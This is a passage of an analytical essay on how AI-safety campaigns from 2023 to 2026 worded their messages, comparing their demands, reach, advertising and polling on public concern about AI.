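The study measured the effect of the coverage as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of a single word. A randomised experiment with 1,470 American adults comes closer. In *Impact of Abstract Versus Concrete Conceptualization of Genetic Modification (GM) Technology*, Tallapragada, Hardy and colleagues (2021) found that describing the technology in concrete rather than abstract language increased support for it and intentions to buy GM products. Wording can therefore affect opinions of GM food, at least immediately, but the experiment provides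 little evidence about the effect of "Frankenfood" in Britain in 1999.

### AI campaigns since 2023

Six major AI campaigns have used quite different words and demands.

| Campaign | Central words | Demand | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "Pause Giant AI Experiments" | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 signatures |
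| Extinction statement, May 2023 | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | No specific policy | Hundreds of researchers and executives |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | "Prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | A ban until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 100,000 signatures |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | "Human control is non-negotiable" | The same ban, plus off switches and independent oversight | More than 40 organisations |
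| Team Human, autumn 2026 | "Keep humans in control of AI" | A global slowdown through international agreements | Creators with more than 300 million subscribers |
| Do Not Accept, November 2026 | "ASI threatens everything we love" | Stopping artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Plans for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York |

None of these campaigns has published an experiment measuring how its messages affected public opinion. Signature and subscriber counts may indicate how widely a message spread, but not whether it persuaded anyone.

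The Future of Life Institute's pause letter made a clear demand, and AI companies ignored it. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction asked for no particular policy, which allowed the heads of leading AI companies to sign it. The Existential Risk Observatory measured a small rise in awareness during those months, but the rise can't be attributed to either text.

The superintelligence statement, also from the Future of Life Institute, again made a specific demand. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, with public support as one of the conditions for lifting it. The institute published a poll on AI in the same month, but the poll didn't measure how the statement affected opinion.

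*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) relies more on an unusual alliance than on expert authority. Its supporters include an AFL-CIO institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. If people judge a slogan mainly by who repeats it, this mix could help keep AI from becoming a partisan issue. No published study has tested whether seeing the list of supporters changes how people respond. The declaration also covers so many subjects that agreeing with its title, or even with most of its text, wouldn't show that someone supports the ban.

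#### Team Human's reach

The Center for AI Safety is behind Team Human's plan to deliver signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Team Human adds up the subscribers of the creators who support it. Mark Rober, who makes science videos, and the educational channel Kurzgesagt account for over a third of the total, with 83.1 million and 25.6 million subscribers. A person who follows both counts twice, many subscribers probably live outside the United States and Europe, and not every subscriber will have seen a video about the campaign. The number of signatures would be a better measure of action, but the campaign's site doesn't give it.

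The creators also have different reasons for signing. One cites the break-in at Hugging Face, another the environment and a third misinformation. "Keep humans in control" is broad enough to cover all three, much as "freeze" united people who disagreed about missiles. That breadth may make it harder for legislators to tell what the signers want, although the site proposes tracking specialised chips and creating an international watchdog.

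Team Human also tries to make its remedy believable by describing on its site how countries limited nuclear weapons, protected the ozone layer and eradicated smallpox. Judging by the research on fear appeals, these examples should help, but they appear further down the page, and someone who has only heard the campaign's name won't see them.

#### "Do Not Accept" and an unexplained word

The research institute MIRI made its film with the creative agency Don't Panic. MIRI's chief executive said the campaign would let people "see what they're being signed up for" and refuse, according to the LessWrong post *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026).

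The post criticises the film for never explaining superintelligence, which the campaign's website doesn't define either. The film shows what people would lose if humanity died out, then makes an appeal to oppose superintelligence, without explaining how superintelligence would cause extinction. rcc argues that most people already think extinction would be bad, so making them feel sad about it doesn't change their minds. In framing theory's terms, the film presents a problem and a remedy but leaves out the cause.

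Two other forum users defended the film. Caleb Biddulph argued that the term "artificial superintelligence" is more or less self-explanatory, that films such as *The Terminator* have made the danger familiar, and that many people respond better when the arguments come after an emotional appeal. Seth Herd thought that almost any advertising was better than none, because people may take silence as a sign that few care. rcc agreed about starting with emotion but doubted that people connect the chatbots they know with killer robots.

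All of them were guessing how other people would react, and all knew far more about AI than the average cinema audience. MIRI could settle the disagreement cheaply by showing the film to randomly chosen people, asking them what superintelligence means and why it might be dangerous, and comparing their answers with those of people who saw a version with one explanatory sentence. It should also ask the second group whether they support a ban, since people may understand the argument and reject it.

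That sentence would need careful wording, because campaigns define superintelligent AI differently. ControlAI describes it as more powerful than any individual, company or nation, while the book by Yudkowsky and Soares defines it as AI that is better than humans at every mental task. A system could meet the book's definition before it had the power that ControlAI describes.

### When the government uses the same word

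The definition became more important in September 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" (*What's In A Name?*, law firm Arnold & Porter, 2026). The order did not change the legal definition of AI. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with the technology.

rcc suspects that many viewers of MIRI's film will confuse its subject with this new name. Biddulph replied that people who don't follow AI news probably haven't heard of the change. No published survey shows who is right. If the official name does catch on, a proposal to ban superintelligence could sound like a proposal to ban chatbots, medical software and everything else the government calls "Super Intelligence". The experiments on "defund the police" suggest that this would cost the campaign support, because people's answers depended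 heavily on which policy they pictured.

The name might also help campaigners by making an obscure word familiar. A survey experiment could compare support for banning "superintelligence" with support for banning "AI that is smarter than humans and that nobody can control", and ask all respondents which systems they think the ban would cover. If support were much lower for the single word, and many people thought it included ChatGPT, campaigners would have good reason to use the longer phrase.

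#### Advertising on both sides

Opponents of strict AI rules have had more money for advertising than supporters. The political fund Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Election results are a poor test of either side's message, because a political fund can help a candidate by advertising about taxes or crime instead of AI.

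AI companies also advertise directly to the public. In July 2026, Anthropic aired a television commercial during a World Cup quarter-final. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, reports that it opens with a burning house and a crowd under surveillance. A voice asks who will "hit the brakes", and the ad cuts to a cemetery. It then turns hopeful, with the tagline "There's hope in hard questions".

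The commercial raises some of the same fears as MIRI's film but presents Anthropic as part of the answer. If viewers found this convincing, they might worry more about AI and still see less need for regulation. Viewers might also wonder why a company that fears the technology is building it. Landymore reports that people mocked the commercial online and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought it was satire. Those reactions come from a rival and from people who post about AI, so they can't show how millions of football fans responded. Anthropic has not published any measurement of how the commercial affected views about regulation.

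### Campaigns, incidents and searches in 2026

The salience of AI rose sharply in the second half of 2026. The table sets Navigator Research's figures beside some of the year's events.

| Month | Events | Share who put AI among their top five priorities |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | None of the campaigns above launched | 7% |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Not available |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's commercial; break-in at Hugging Face | Not available |
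| August 2026 | METR's investigation of the break-in | 11% |
| September 2026 | AI company heads call for a slowdown; order on "Super Intelligence" | 16% |
| October 2026 | "Super Intelligence Force"; final full month before the midterm elections | 21% |
| November 2026 | Do Not Accept | Not available |

Ten of the 14 points came after August. "Do Not Accept" launched after the October poll, so it can't have contributed to any of them. Team Human was active that autumn and may have helped, but so may statements from inside the AI industry. Team Human says on its own site that the heads of all four leading AI companies had called publicly for a slowdown, and that more than 1,300 of their employees had asked governments to make one possible. News like that reaches people who have never heard of the campaign.

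The break-in at Hugging Face is another plausible cause, but its timing doesn't show that it changed opinion either. Views of AI had already become more negative by March, four months before it happened, and most participants in Engagious' August focus groups hadn't heard of it. The incident may have mattered mainly because politicians, journalists and campaigners kept mentioning it.

Search data can show when people became curious about a subject, but not what they thought of it. Google Trends, the usual source, reports searches on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the highest point in the chosen comparison, so even a peak may represent few searches. Trippenbach and colleagues found two rises, one in searches for "AI extinction" in May 2023 and one in searches for "AI regulation" in August 2025. AI was prominent in the news both times, so people may have been responding to the coverage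 and not to any campaign's words.

Their data end before the 2026 campaigns. Google also reports searches by city, so MIRI could check whether searches for "superintelligence" rose more in New York than in cities without its outdoor advertising. Even a clear difference would be evidence only of curiosity, and some people might be searching to find out what the word means.
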